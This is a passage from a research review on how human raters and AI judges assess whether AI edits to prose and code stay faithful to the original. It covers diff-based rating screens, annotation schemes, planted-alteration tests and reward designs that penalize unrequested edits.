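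The comparison also can't isolate the effect of seeing the edits, because the two methods differed in what the annotators saw, what they had to decide, and whether they or a formula produced the ranking. The systems tested are also old. The most recent kind of model was GPT-3.5, and several others date from 2019 or 2020.

The SEEDA annotators agreed with one another less about edits (0.28) than about sentences (0.41). This is surprising because the professional translators in the study by Song and colleagues agreed more when they marked errors in pairs of translations than when they ranked the translations. One likely reason is that the SEEDA annotators first had to decide what counted as an error in the student's sentence, so they could start from different lists of errors. A disagreement over a single edit could then change the order of two versions with similar scores.

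### Developers comparing patches

Three software developers with five to ten years of experience agreed much more closely when Zhu and colleagues asked them directly about fidelity. They compared 100 pairs of patches, which are sets of changes to existing code, usually shown as diffs. Both patches in a pair repaired the same broken function and passed all its tests. The team hid which model wrote each patch and balanced the order in which the patches appeared.

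For each pair, the developers said which patch was easier to review and understand, and which more faithfully preserved the original implementation. The team then compared the majority's answers with excess edit distance, which measures how much more a repair changes than the smallest known fix.

| | Easier to review | More faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among developers (kappa) | 0.690 | 0.850 |
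| Pairs on which all three agreed | 77 of 100 | 89 of 100 |
| Majority matched excess edit distance | 94.8% | 96.9% |
| Majority matched added complexity | 72.7% | 69.2% |

The last two rows leave out pairs on which the developers had no majority or called a tie. Added complexity measures how many branches and levels of nesting a patch adds, and it matched the developers' answers much less often than the size of the change did.

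These results show that people can judge the faithfulness of code edits consistently, which was not obvious from SEEDA. But every developer both saw patches and answered a question about faithfulness, so we can't tell how much each contributed to their consistency. The developers might have done almost as well if they had seen two complete functions and answered the same question, since the functions are short.

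The results also don't show which patch the developers would have chosen. Someone can recognize that a patch adds an unrequested check for empty lists and still want the check. The close match with edit distance suggests that the developers may have treated "more faithful" as "smaller", although a small change can do more damage than a large one.

The three developers were volunteers from outside the research group who knew the researchers personally. Blinding made it harder for them to favor a particular model, but three people are too few to represent developers in general.

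### Changing only the display

Wu and Masson (2026) came closer to isolating the effect of the display. In *AInimation*, they tested animations that turn a user's prompt into the AI's response. When the AI has corrected a text, deleted characters fade out on a red background and new ones fade in on green, so the animation works like a brief diff.

In one experiment, 16 people estimated how many words or picture elements an AI had removed and added. For the text task, they read a passage and then saw a version with corrected grammar, either through an animation or all at once. The corrected text disappeared three seconds after the animation ended. Without the animation, it stayed on screen for the same total time, so participants had longer to study the finished text. They then gave each estimate on a scale from 0 to 10.

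The errors in the two estimates added up to an average of 7.75 words without the animation and 1.88 with it. The task and the viewing time were the same, so the difference is good evidence that showing changes helps people notice them. The effect may be a different size for raters, because they can usually take as long as they like and look back at the original. Participants also only counted changes, and didn't say whether the changes were acceptable or which of two edits they preferred.

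In another experiment, participants rated how confident they were that the AI had followed an instruction, such as to modify only one sentence. The animation raised their confidence by 1.5 points on a five-point scale for tasks of this kind. Every response in the experiment did follow its instruction, so their confidence was justified, but the experiment can't show whether the animation would have helped them catch a response that didn't.

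Two studies of AI judges add some evidence on whether showing a judge the changes affects its verdicts as well as what it notices. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Editing Gap in LLMs*, used a language model to select good examples of editing for a training set. One version of the judge received the full edited text, and another received a diff. For each version, people then checked 100 of the edits it had scored at nine or above, and failed any that changed something outside the request. They judged 85% of the edits chosen from the full text to be correct, compared with 94% of those chosen from the diff.

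With samples of this size, the true difference could plausibly be from about 1 to 17 percentage points. A diff also contains the words that an edit deleted, so part of the gain may come from information about the original rather than from how the diff presents it. Still, in this case, changing the display led a judge to approve fewer unfaithful edits.

Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, tested whether judges are more likely to miss a change in meaning when more of the text is rewritten. The study used 80 passages, each with one *planted alteration*, a change inserted on purpose, such as "roughly 1.5 percent" becoming "exactly 1.5 percent". In one condition, the rest of the passage stayed the same. In another, a model reworded the rest but kept the altered sentence word for word. Four AI judges compared each version with the original and decided whether it preserved the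 meaning. The table shows the share of altered passages that each judge wrongly approved.

| Judge | Planted alteration only | Same alteration in a wider rewrite | Wider rewrite, with a checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

All four judges could see the original, yet they approved the same alteration far more often when the sentences around it had changed too. If human raters behave similarly, a stylistic rewrite distracts them with better prose and also makes a change in meaning look like one more difference in wording.

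Using the checklist, the judges had to check each claim for changes in certainty, frequency, scope and similar features, and this removed most of the wrong approvals. In an earlier round with other passages, Kaliutau also showed the judges word-by-word diffs, but the checklist reduced their wrong approvals more than the diffs did.

DeepSeek's verdicts on one edit suggest why. The judge rejected a change from "often" to "always" when that was the only change. It approved the same change within a wider rewrite, calling it minor, but rejected it again when given the checklist. It noticed the change each time, so a diff would have added no information. The judge needed a standard for deciding whether the change mattered.

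The checklist may also have made the judges reject good rewrites, but the study couldn't detect this because it included no faithful paraphrases. The passages that the judges should have accepted differed from the original only in having a new heading.

### The case for fluent rewrites

Someone could object that raters who prefer the smoother text aren't missing anything, because fluent writing is what users want. Researchers in grammar correction have made this argument for years. Napoles, Sakaguchi and Tetreault (2017), in *JFLEG*, illustrate it with a learner's sentence about getting people to buy something. These are the main parts that the two kinds of correction changed:

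| Learner's words | Minimal edit | Fluency edit |
|---|---|---|
| "creat impression such well" | "create an impression so well" | "create such a good impression" |
| "are drag to buy it" | "are dragged to buy it" | "are compelled to buy it" |

The minimal edit is grammatical, but no native speaker would write it. The fluency edit changes more words and makes the learner's point clearer. A measure that counts changes would favor the minimal edit, even though the fluency edit arguably serves the learner better. If the learner had asked for natural English, the rewording would not be unrequested.

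Napoles and colleagues asked crowdworkers to make 1,511 sentences sound natural while keeping the original words and structure as far as possible, and collected four corrections of each sentence. The workers mostly did this with small changes. Of 100 corrections the team examined, 69% contained at least one small repair of a word or two and 25% contained a fluency edit.

The same study shows the danger of judging by fluency. Two of the researchers ranked the output of four correction systems and placed one clearly ahead, though it had changed the meaning of 15 of the 100 sentences they examined. One learner had written, in broken English, that advertising makes people buy things they hadn't planned to. The system returned "First, please let me buy something bad." Its high rank was defensible, because the other systems left more errors uncorrected. The system dates from 2016, so the 15% is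 weak evidence about current models, but a ranking of overall quality can still hide changes in meaning.

*Evaluation of really good grammatical error correction* (Östling, Gillholm and colleagues, 2023) makes a related objection to automatic scoring. With most test sets, a correction is scored against a reference that a person wrote while staying close to the original, so a good paraphrase loses points for being different. The team instead had a native speaker rate corrections of 192 sentences written by learners of Swedish, on a scale of 1 to 4 for grammar, fluency and preservation of meaning. The human corrections included one set by someone told to stay close to the text and another by someone free to change as much as necessary.

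| Version | Grammar | Fluency | Meaning | Sentences with a moderate or substantial change in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 24 |
| GPT-3 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 28 |
| Human, staying close | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4 |
| Human, rewriting freely | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 5 |

GPT-3 rewrote much more than the rule-based checker, but the two were about equally bad at preserving the meaning. The person who rewrote freely preserved the meaning almost as well as the person who stayed close to the original. So the amount of rewriting is a poor predictor of whether an edit preserves the meaning.

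The comparison somewhat favors the humans. They started from an earlier correction whose author had read the whole essay, and the rater used that same correction as the standard for meaning. GPT-3 received single sentences, and 8 of its 28 failures involved sentences that nobody could interpret without more context. The other 20 failures are still four or five times either human's total.

Östling and colleagues argue convincingly against penalizing every change, but their argument is no reason to hide the changes from raters. A rater with a diff can approve a large rewrite that keeps the meaning and reject a one-word edit that changes it. The SEEDA results also ease the worry that judging edit by edit would penalize good writing, since human fluency edits still ranked first.

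### When writers judge the result

The best way to learn whether users want fluent rewrites would be to show them the changes to their own drafts and ask. The available studies of writers come close to this but don't do exactly that.

In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, by Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 81 people worked on texts for which personal style matters, such as wedding vows and letters of apology. For some of the texts, they listed the details they wanted to include, received a draft from a language model and edited it until it sounded like them. They wrote the others without help. They then rated how well each text captured their style.

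On average, participants rated the edited drafts as just as true to their own style as the texts they had written alone. On a model-based measure of stylistic similarity, however, editing had moved the drafts toward the participants' own writing, but the drafts were still much closer to the AI's style. The participants' ratings and the model's scores were only weakly correlated, at 0.24.

Baumler and colleagues suggest that writers may overlook traces of AI style or may not mind them. If they don't mind them, a diff would reveal some stylistic rewrites that writers consider harmless. The participants were more alert to content. They reported correcting facts in about 31% of the drafts, and one replaced "Zoom" with "WhatsApp video call", correcting a mistake that an outside rater could hardly have recognized without knowing what the writer knew.

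However, the participants were editing a model's draft, not reviewing a model's edits to their own draft. They had no earlier version in their own words, so a diff could not have shown them what they had lost.

*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) suggests that polish can also make writers less inclined to revise a text. Researchers who didn't know an abstract's source considered AI-written abstracts closer to ready for submission and intended to change them less. Those with doctorates went against the average and edited the AI-written abstracts substantially more. Expertise may therefore make people less willing to accept a text just because it reads well, though the study concerned whole abstracts, not individual changes.

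Writers who can see the changes don't always examine them. *TreeWriter* (2026) describes a tool for planning and writing long documents with AI. The tool highlights the AI's edits and asks for confirmation before applying them. Participants liked the highlighting, and one asked, while using an ordinary editor for comparison, whether an external diff tool was allowed. Yet many said they often accepted the AI's suggestions without looking closely.

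## How should a rating screen show changes to the original?

A rating screen should mark each change to the original and ask the rater whether the user requested it and how much harm it does. No known study has compared rating screens for AI edits, so the best guides are methods that researchers have tested on related tasks, such as simplifying Wikipedia articles and checking translations.

### Ways to display the changes

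The simplest design puts the original in a third column beside the two outputs, so the rater no longer has to scroll back to the prompt to read it. But this design doesn't mark the differences, so the rater still has to find them all, and three columns of a long report are hard to keep lined up. Linked scrolling would help with the alignment. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) describes a grading tool in which selecting a comment scrolls the essay to the sentences it concerns. The tool also has a collapsible panel that shows graders a diff between a student's first and revised drafts.

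An inline diff marks changes within the text. Deleted words stay in place but are struck out, so a rater reading output B sees the deleted sentence about the two failed pumps. But the marks make the text harder to read and its style harder to judge. The diff for B, for example, adds 13 deleted words to the output's 23.

A screen can keep the text cleaner by showing each change only when the reader points at it. In *Beyond the Chat*, Laban, Vig and colleagues (2023) describe InkSync, a text editor they built for working with AI suggestions, which offers both this view and an inline one. *IRIS* (2026), which displays a document's history, also puts its diffs in pop-ups. Pop-ups suit writers who are curious about a particular sentence, but a hurried rater may never open the one that shows an important change. An inline diff with a button that hides the marks would work better for raters.

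A list of deletions is much quicker to read. For B, it would contain "has", "probably", "Two pumps failed in the second week." and "dont order more untill". The list shows dropped content but not insertions, so it would be empty if a model changed "it probably reduces leaks" to "it probably never reduces leaks".

In edit-by-edit judgment, the rater gives a verdict on each change. This takes the most time, but the rater can't skip a change without leaving a blank. The screen also has to separate the changes enough for the rater to judge each one. *VibeJam* (2026), a platform for studying how people build websites with AI, shows the AI's edits as diffs, with buttons to accept or reject all the edits in a file or in the whole codebase. A rater with only those buttons couldn't accept a needed repair without also accepting a needless rewrite in the same file.

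These designs work well together. A screen could show an inline diff of each output and a list of changes to label, with a button to show the original and the clean outputs.

### How a program finds the changes

A diff program compares two finished texts without a record of how one became the other. It treats each text as a sequence of units, such as words, and looks for the *longest common subsequence*, the longest series of units that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without other units in between. The program marks everything else in the original as deleted and everything else in the output as inserted.

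Ignoring punctuation, the engineer's note has 30 words, output B has 23, and their longest common subsequence has 17. The diff therefore contains 30 − 17 = 13 deleted words and 23 − 17 = 6 inserted ones. A longer common subsequence means fewer changes, so the longest one gives the shortest diff.

Myers (1986), in *An O(ND) Difference Algorithm and Its Variations*, treated the search as a shortest-path problem on a grid. Here is the grid for turning "it probably reduces leaks" into "it reduces leaks", with the original down the side and the output across the top:

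| | Start | it | reduces | leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | **0** | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **it** | 1 | **0** | 1 | 2 |
| **probably** | 2 | **1** | 2 | 3 |
| **reduces** | 3 | 2 | **1** | 2 |
| **leaks** | 4 | 3 | 2 | **1** |

A step down deletes a word and costs 1, and a step to the right inserts a word and costs 1. A diagonal step keeps a word and costs nothing, but is possible only where the two words match. Each cell holds the lowest cost of reaching it:

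> If the words match, cost = the cost of the cell diagonally above and to the left
>
> If not, cost = 1 + the lower of the costs of the cell above and the cell to the left

The path with the fewest edits, in bold, keeps "it", deletes "probably" and keeps the last two words. Myers's algorithm follows the paths with the fewest edits first instead of filling in the whole grid, so it is fast when the texts are similar, as they are after a faithful proofread.

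A diff built this way marks every changed word, because applying its deletions and insertions to the original produces exactly the output. A list of changes written by a language model is not guaranteed to be complete. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BDiff*, tested language models on comparing two versions of a program and found the results unreliable.

But two texts can have more than one correct diff. In *Analyzing and Evaluating the Behavior of Git Diff and Merge*, Glodny (2025) gives the example of "ab" becoming "ba", where a program can keep either letter and show the other as deleted and inserted. Git, the tool that most programmers use to track versions of their code, offers four diff algorithms that sometimes mark the same change differently. Glodny constructed files in which one of them marks the whole rest of the file when a single line changes. A company that compares rating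 screens should therefore use the same algorithm throughout.

### Choosing the unit

The unit of comparison determines how large a change looks. All three outputs correct "untill" to "until", but the correction looks different at each level:

| Unit | What the rater sees | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Character | One "l" struck out | Rewording breaks up into scattered letters |
| Word | "untill" struck out and "until" inserted | A long rewrite produces many marks |
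| Sentence | The whole last sentence replaced | Small and serious changes look the same |
| Line | The whole note replaced, if it is stored as one line | A paragraph with one correction looks rewritten |

A character-by-character diff works well for spelling fixes but badly for rewording. When B changes "dont order more" to "hold further orders", the shortest such diff treats the *r*, *e* and *r* of "order" as unchanged letters in "further", and the *o*, *r* and *e* of "more" as unchanged letters in "orders". The rater would see scattered letter edits instead of one phrase replacing another.

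Marking changes by sentence has the opposite problem. The screen would mark the first sentence as replaced in both outputs A and C, though A only corrected a verb and C also removed the engineer's doubt. The rater would have to compare the two sentences word by word to see which change was serious.

Comparing word by word is a good compromise for prose, provided that the program treats punctuation marks as separate units. According to the Git documentation page *diff options*, Git's word diff splits text at spaces by default, so it would treat "pumps," and "pumps" as different words and mark the whole word when B drops the comma. InkSync also compares words. Its designers asked the AI to include a few neighboring words with each correction, so that a writer sees "a trip too to Paris" with "too" struck out, rather than just "too to".

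*A Novel Refactoring and Semantic Aware Abstract Syntax Tree Differencing Tool* (2024) notes that most code review tools, including GitHub's, apply Myers's algorithm to whole lines. If a model repairs the pass-mark function by changing `>` to `>=`, a plain line diff shows one line deleted and a nearly identical one added. Highlighting the changed symbol within the line would save the rater from searching for it.

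### Turning marks into judgments

Even when people can see a change, they often accept a bad one. In an InkSync experiment, 35 people customized travel emails with an AI instructed to insert false information about half the time. The editor marked every suggested change, yet participants kept out only 23.4% of the false ones. When the editor also warned them about new information and suggested web searches to check it, they kept out 43.5%. Adding a separate check of the finished email raised the share stopped or caught to 73%.

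These rates are weak evidence about fidelity, because participants had to check facts about places such as Madagascar, which they couldn't do from the original email. But they show that people need a reason to examine a marked change and a way to check it. InkSync's warning would also have missed the worst change to the pump note, because it covered added information but not lost information.

A rating sheet can supply the questions, but the marks in a diff don't always match the decisions a rater has to make. In output B, the diff marks the missing comma, the missing "probably" and the added "found that" separately, but together they make one change, from a tentative result to a firm one. A diff may also mark "dont order more untill" as a single replacement, although that replacement combines a requested spelling correction with an unrequested rewording.

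In *SWIPE*, Laban, Vig and colleagues (2023) tested a way of grouping marks. They aligned the introductions of Wikipedia articles with their Simple English versions, and a program marked the insertions and deletions. Four annotators, three of them active editors of Simple English Wikipedia, then grouped related marks and gave each group one of 19 labels. An average document had 15.2 marks but only 7.8 groups, and took 1.3 minutes to annotate. About 43% of the groups crossed sentence boundaries, so a screen that showed one sentence at a time would have split them.

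The SWIPE annotators could join marks but not split them. A rating screen should allow both. Without splitting, the correction of "untill" will get the same label as "hold further orders". Raters also need to join marks that make sense only together. Kobayashi and colleagues dealt with cases in which a system deleted "law's" in one place and inserted "of the law" in another, and they counted such edits as valid only if both were present.

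The next question is how many labels to use. In *Understanding Iterative Revision from Human-Written Text*, Du, Raheja and colleagues (2022) built IteraTeR, a collection of revisions to Wikipedia articles, news stories and scientific abstracts. Annotators labeled 22% of 4,018 edits as changing the meaning, and sorted most of the rest by whether they were meant to improve fluency, clarity, coherence or style. The annotators agreed only modestly at first (a kappa of 0.36), but agreement rose to 0.50 after linguists relabeled the edits that had no majority label.

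Much of the disagreement was about the purpose of an edit. Annotators disagreed on 1,023 of the 1,601 edits that were finally labeled clarity, often because one of them had chosen coherence or style instead. A rater judging fidelity doesn't need those distinctions. It matters much more whether the user asked for the change and whether it altered the meaning. Neither SWIPE nor IteraTeR tested the first question, because the people who made those revisions weren't following a user's request.

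Rating the effect of each edit has been tested more. Heineman, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Dancing Between Success and Failure*, developed SALSA, a scheme for judging simplified sentences. Annotators select each edit, say whether it leaves the sentence with less, more, the same or different information, classify it, and rate how much it helps or harms from 1 to 3. Annotators agreed well on where content had been deleted (an alpha of 0.75) but poorly on where words had been reordered (0.12). A diff could propose the edits automatically, so that raters could concentrate on judging them.

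The SALSA screen runs on Thresh, a tool for building such screens (Heineman, Dou and Xu, 2023). Annotators can select words in the original, in the output or in both. Many other screens allow marks only on the output, so annotators can't select a sentence that was deleted.

### Why raters should also give an overall score

An experiment with translations shows that adding up marks is not enough. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) had bilingual speakers and translators mark the errors in English-to-German translations as minor or major, with a special tag for omissions, and then score each passage from 0 to 100. They compared this with a more detailed method, in which trained specialists also categorized each error and a formula turned the marks into a score.

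| | Error Span Annotation | Detailed method |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per paragraph, all raters together | 29 s | 38 s |
| Average of each rater's own median | 34 s | 49 s |
| Correlation between scores from different groups | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Scored an intact passage above a damaged copy | 86% | 78% |
| Marked the damaged words | 56% | 76% |

The simpler method was faster, and scores from different groups of raters agreed more closely. Comparing agreement isn't quite fair, though, because one of the two groups using the detailed method had worked earlier with a different interface.

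The last two rows come from attention checks in which the researchers replaced part of a translation with random words. Raters using the simpler method left the random words unmarked 44% of the time, but they usually still gave the damaged passage a lower score. The scores they gave directly also matched independent expert judgments better than scores calculated from their marks alone. Raters' overall impressions evidently include information that their marks leave out.

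### A procedure for rating edits

The following procedure combines these ideas. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Read the request and the original before either output, and decide what the request permits.
2. Go through each output's diff. Join marks that form one change, and split any mark that contains several.
3. Label each change *requested* if the user asked for it, *necessary* if a requested change depends on it, and *unrequested* otherwise.
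4. Rate the harm of each unrequested change: 0 for none, 1 for slight, 2 for a changed claim or behavior, and 3 for something that could cause a bad decision or break a program. Choose "can't tell" if the answer depends on facts only the user knows.
5. Note any requested change that the output failed to make.
6. Hide the marks and read each output from beginning to end. Correct the sheet if something reads wrong.
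7. Give an overall preference, with "tie" and "neither" as options.

Reading the original first helps raters judge both outputs against it instead of against each other. Step 5 is necessary because a diff marks only changes, so it doesn't show errors the model overlooked. Step 6 guards against edits that look valid separately but together damage the sentence, such as the SEEDA correction that no longer mentioned telling the relatives.

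Raters state their preference separately in step 7, so they can be honest about changes they like. For example, a programmer who asked only for type annotations may be glad that the model also fixed a bug. The programmer can label the fix unrequested and still prefer the output that contains it.

Here is a completed sheet for the pump note. The harm ratings are one rater's judgment, and another rater might reasonably choose different numbers.

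| Change | Label | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects "has tested" | Requested | Done | Done | Done |
| Corrects "dont" | Requested | Done | Done, by replacing it | Done |
| Corrects "untill" | Requested | Done | Done | Done |
| Removes the doubt in "probably" | Unrequested | – | Harm 2 | Harm 2 |
| Drops the two failures | Unrequested | – | Harm 3 | Harm 3 |
| Changes "order more" to "further orders", with "hold" | Unrequested | – | Harm 1 | – |
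| **Fidelity penalty (total harm)** | | **0** | **6** | **5** |
| **Overall preference** | | **First** | **Second** | **Third** |

B and C each lose 5 points for two alterations they share. A choice between B and C would record no penalty for either alteration. The rater finds B's wording smoother, so the comparison would store B as the good example, although B has the larger penalty.

A total is easy to calculate, but it grows with the length of the text. Kocmi and colleagues point out that if a passage and its translation were both repeated, a penalty based on counting errors would double, though the quality would be the same. Six trivial changes to a long report could also add up to B's penalty. The record should therefore keep the individual ratings, including the highest one, as well as the total.

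### Testing a screen with planted alterations

To measure how well a screen works, a researcher needs to know which alterations the raters should find. One way is to take 200 edits that careful checkers have confirmed are faithful and plant one alteration in a copy of each. The untouched versions serve as controls. The researcher assigns raters at random to a screen with or without a diff and makes sure that nobody sees both versions of the same edit.

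Suppose raters find 40 of the 200 planted alterations without a diff and 120 of 200 with one. These invented results give detection rates of 20% and 60%. The usual 95% margin of error for a rate p based on n judgments is

> margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

This gives a margin of about 5.5 percentage points either way for the first rate and 6.8 for the second. The 40-point difference has a margin of about 8.8 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. In the pump example, this improvement would raise raters' detection rate from well below the break-even rate of about 41% to well above it.

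The formula assumes that the 200 judgments are independent. If ten people make 20 judgments each, a few unusually careful raters can shift the result, and the true margins will be wider. More raters with fewer judgments each would give a more reliable answer.

A rater who flags every change will find every planted alteration, so a higher detection rate doesn't prove that the screen is better. Raters' false alarms on the controls also have to be compared. Suppose raters wrongly flag something in 10 of the 200 controls without a diff. If they flag 20 with a diff, the screen has helped them find many more alterations with only 10 more false alarms. If they flag 90, the 80 extra finds have come with 80 extra false alarms, and the diff may only have made raters more willing to object.

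The planted alterations should resemble the mistakes that models make. Random words, like those in the translation checks, are too easy to spot. Kaliutau's change from "roughly" to "exactly" is a better example. The set should also include dropped sentences, altered numbers and needless rewording, and some alterations should appear in both outputs of a pair. Results for each kind of alteration matter more than the average, since an average detection rate of 60% could mean that raters found 95% of dropped sentences and only 25% of missing hedges.

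Raters who find an alteration in every second text will soon start looking for one. Mixing a few planted alterations into a lot of ordinary work would give a more realistic detection rate, though collecting enough ratings of altered texts would take longer. The researcher should also record the time per comparison, because a screen that doubles the detection rate but takes five times as long may not be worth using for every pair.

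### How diff displays can mislead raters

The most obvious danger is that raters will penalize every edit. Red and green marks make a correct repair look as conspicuous as a harmful one, and a model that returned the engineer's note unchanged would have no marks. The sheet therefore records the requested corrections as well as the damage. SALSA likewise gives credit for good edits, because its designers worried that counting only errors would favor bland output over more ambitious rewriting. Fewer edits also don't guarantee better ones, since two older models in their results changed very little and still had high error rates.

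Moved text causes a different kind of false alarm. If a model moves the sentence about the failed pumps to the end of the note, an ordinary diff shows it as deleted in one place and inserted in another. A rater who sees only the deletion, or relies on a list of deletions, may report that the model removed the sentence. In *IRIS*, cut and pasted text also appears as a deletion and an insertion, and it loses its revision history.

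Lu and colleagues describe a real change to a Python program in which a developer moved a three-line block and also copied it to a second place. Git's diff showed 4 deleted lines and 13 added ones, and the reader had to work out how they were related. Their program detects moved and copied blocks, and its diffs contained at least 28% fewer changes on average than those of other text-based tools. It ignores single-line moves by default because short matches are often coincidences. A rating screen for prose could similarly search the output for each deleted sentence and label any match as moved.

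Git can already color moved lines differently, and one of its summaries gives little weight to lines that only moved within a file. But raters should still read moved text in its new position, because a sentence about failures can seem to be about a different product if it now follows a paragraph about that product.

In code, formatting changes can hide the changes that matter. If a model reformats a file while fixing one line, a line diff may mark hundreds of lines that do what they did before. Hiding changes in spacing removes much of this noise, but it is risky in Python, where indentation is part of the program. Suppose a function adds up a list of scores in a loop and then returns the total. Indenting the return statement by four spaces can put it inside the loop, so the function returns after the first score.

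Tools that compare the structure of the code can ignore harmless formatting and still catch a change like that. However, they need a separate parser for each programming language and can fail on code it can't parse. The changes they report also don't always match what the programmer did. Because reformatting may itself be unrequested, it would be safer to collapse formatting changes under a visible label that the rater can expand.

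Checking every marked change can also tire raters. At 34 seconds per paragraph, the average for Error Span Annotation, a rater would need about 23 minutes to check two versions of a 20-paragraph report. Most of the changes would probably be harmless, so raters would be tempted to stop reading them. In the SALSA study, only 16% of the models' edits were errors, but 63% of the simplifications by GPT-3.5 and one of the other models contained at least one error. A rater who skimmed because most edits were good would often have missed a bad one.

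A screen could reduce the rater's work by listing likely meaning changes first, but it shouldn't hide the other edits. Du and colleagues' 2022 model for classifying edits found 69% of those that changed the meaning, and only 44% of the edits it labeled as meaning changes were labeled correctly. A current model would probably do better, but raters can't catch a change that the software wrongly hides.

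Small edits, such as deleting "probably" or adding "not", can greatly change what a text means. A screen could highlight any change to numbers, names, negations and words that express doubt. For code, it could run the original and each output on the same inputs and show where the results differ. VibeJam does part of this by letting users preview the website or run tests before they accept a change.

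A diff is little help when a request leads a model to change nearly every sentence. In that case, it works better for the rater to check the output against a list of the original's claims.

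## How can fidelity be built into the training signal?

A diff-aware rating sheet can record a fidelity penalty of 6 for output B of the pump note and 5 for output C. Those numbers affect the model only if the company trains on them. If it stores only the overall preference for B over C, the record is the same as one from a rater who never looked at the engineer's original.

### What a single label loses

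A better screen helps when only one output has an alteration, because a rater who notices the missing failures is more likely to choose A over B. But a single label still can't record the rater's reason or a loss that both outputs share.

A company can instead keep the penalty and subtract it from a score for quality:

> reward = polish − w × fidelity penalty

In the earlier example, B's polish was worth 0.6 more than A's. Suppose C is as polished as A and the weight w is 0.25. Then A scores 0, B scores 0.6 − 1.5 = −0.9, and C scores −1.25. The rater still prefers B to C, but both now score below A, the faithful proofread.

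Even this penalty works only if the model sometimes produces a faithful version. Some training methods reward an output for beating the average of several outputs for the same request, so the penalty cancels out when they all share the same omission, as it does in a pair. Larger groups make this less common. If a model drops the failures in 90% of its outputs, both outputs in a pair will omit them 81% of the time, but all 16 outputs in a larger group will omit them only 19% of the time (0.9¹⁶).

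### Separate scores for rewriting

In *Dr Genré*, Li, Nham and colleagues (2025) used three scores to train a Google model to rewrite text. Agreement measures whether the output follows the instruction, coherence measures whether it is internally consistent, and conciseness measures how little it changes the original text. A language model supplied the judgments behind the agreement and coherence scores, and a program calculated the conciseness score. The reward is a weighted sum of the three, with different weights for correcting facts, changing style and revising emails.

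One of their examples shows why the smallest edit isn't always the best. A text states that Annette Kowalski's birth date is not publicly known, and later that the age difference between her and the painter Bob Ross is not known either. If a model fills in only the birth date, the text contradicts itself, so the model also needs to update the statement about the age difference. It doesn't need to change the mention of Ross's lymphoma.

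The team tested several methods on correcting factual errors:

| Method | Agreement | Coherence | Amount changed, relative to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace only the wrong claims | 0.92 | 0.41 | 1.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.80 | 0.54 | 2.1% |
| Three rewards, same weights for every task | 0.79 | 0.65 | 5.8% |
| Three rewards, weights chosen for each task | 0.79 | 0.64 | 2.7% |

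Replacing only the wrong claims changed the least text but produced the least coherent results. Choosing the weights for each task halved the editing with almost no loss of coherence.

However, none of the three scores directly checks whether the output kept the original's meaning. The coherence score depends only on the revised text, so a pump note without "probably" would still score well, and the conciseness score would count the deletion as one changed word. *LLM-based Rewriting of Inappropriate Argumentation using Reinforcement Learning from Machine Feedback* (2024) describes an earlier system that did score content preservation, weighing it against how appropriate the argument had become.

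Li and colleagues also had a language model judge the email revisions side by side. In one example, the model preferred an email partly because it ended with "Celebrate with me!" The user had asked for more enthusiasm, so the addition was defensible, but in explaining its choice, the model didn't address whether either email had kept the original's content.

### A penalty for excess edits

For code, a program can calculate the penalty. Zhu and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, on 4,141 programs that they had broken with one to ten bugs each. In the reinforcement learning version, the model attempted each repair 16 times, and every attempt received a reward:

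> If the repair passes the tests, reward = 0.1 − excess edit distance
>
> If it fails, reward = −0.2

A passing repair therefore scores the same as a failed one when 0.1 − excess = −0.2, which means an excess of 0.3. Beyond that point, a working repair scores worse than a broken one. The needless check for an empty list from the pass-mark example shows how this can happen:

| Repair | Excess | Reward |
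|---|---|---|
| Smallest repair | 0 | 0.10 |
| Needless check in a function of 110 tokens | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Same check in the 11-token pass-mark function | 0.32 | −0.22 |
| Any failed repair | Not used | −0.20 |

Most teachers would prefer a program with a redundant check to one that miscounts the passing students. The formula can also penalize a valid repair for differing from the known one. Limiting the penalty so that every working repair scores above every failed one would avoid the worst cases, but it would also discourage very large rewrites less.

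Zhu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with three other methods. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate the known smallest repairs. A variant trained it to imitate the three smallest working repairs from eight of its own attempts. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trained it to prefer its smallest working repair to its largest. The team then tested each model on 400 programs with familiar kinds of bugs and 400 with new kinds, such as `min` in place of `max`.

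| Method | Pass rate, familiar bugs | Pass rate, new bugs | Excess, new bugs | Change in general coding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.932 | 0.458 | −0.008 | −14.9 points |
| Imitating its own small repairs | 0.782 | 0.780 | 0.107 | −6.9 points |
| DPO | 0.752 | 0.787 | 0.092 | −4.6 points |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.802 | 0.782 | 0.050 | +0.6 points |

The model trained with supervised fine-tuning failed the tests on more than half of the new bugs. Its excess on these bugs looks best, but that figure is misleading because the average covers only repairs that passed. The figure is slightly negative because 21% of the passing repairs changed fewer tokens than the reference repair. The model had learned to reverse the bugs it saw in training, and a user who gave it a different bug would usually get back broken code.

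DPO and reinforcement learning repaired almost the same number of the 400 programs with new bugs, differing by two, but reinforcement learning left about half as much excess. This may be because a DPO pair records only which repair is smaller, while the reward includes the amount. Another possible reason is that reinforcement learning scores new attempts as the model changes, whereas the DPO pairs all came from the model before training. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. The number of attempts matters less, because reinforcement learning with eight attempts per program still reached a pass rate of 0.763 with an excess of 0.030.

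When the team rewarded correctness alone, without the edit penalty, the excess on new bugs was 0.189, nearly four times as high as with the full reward, and the pass rate was lower, at 0.735. Adding a penalty for extra branches and nesting to the full reward also raised the excess, to 0.151. Zhu and colleagues think this measure of complexity is too coarse for small repairs.

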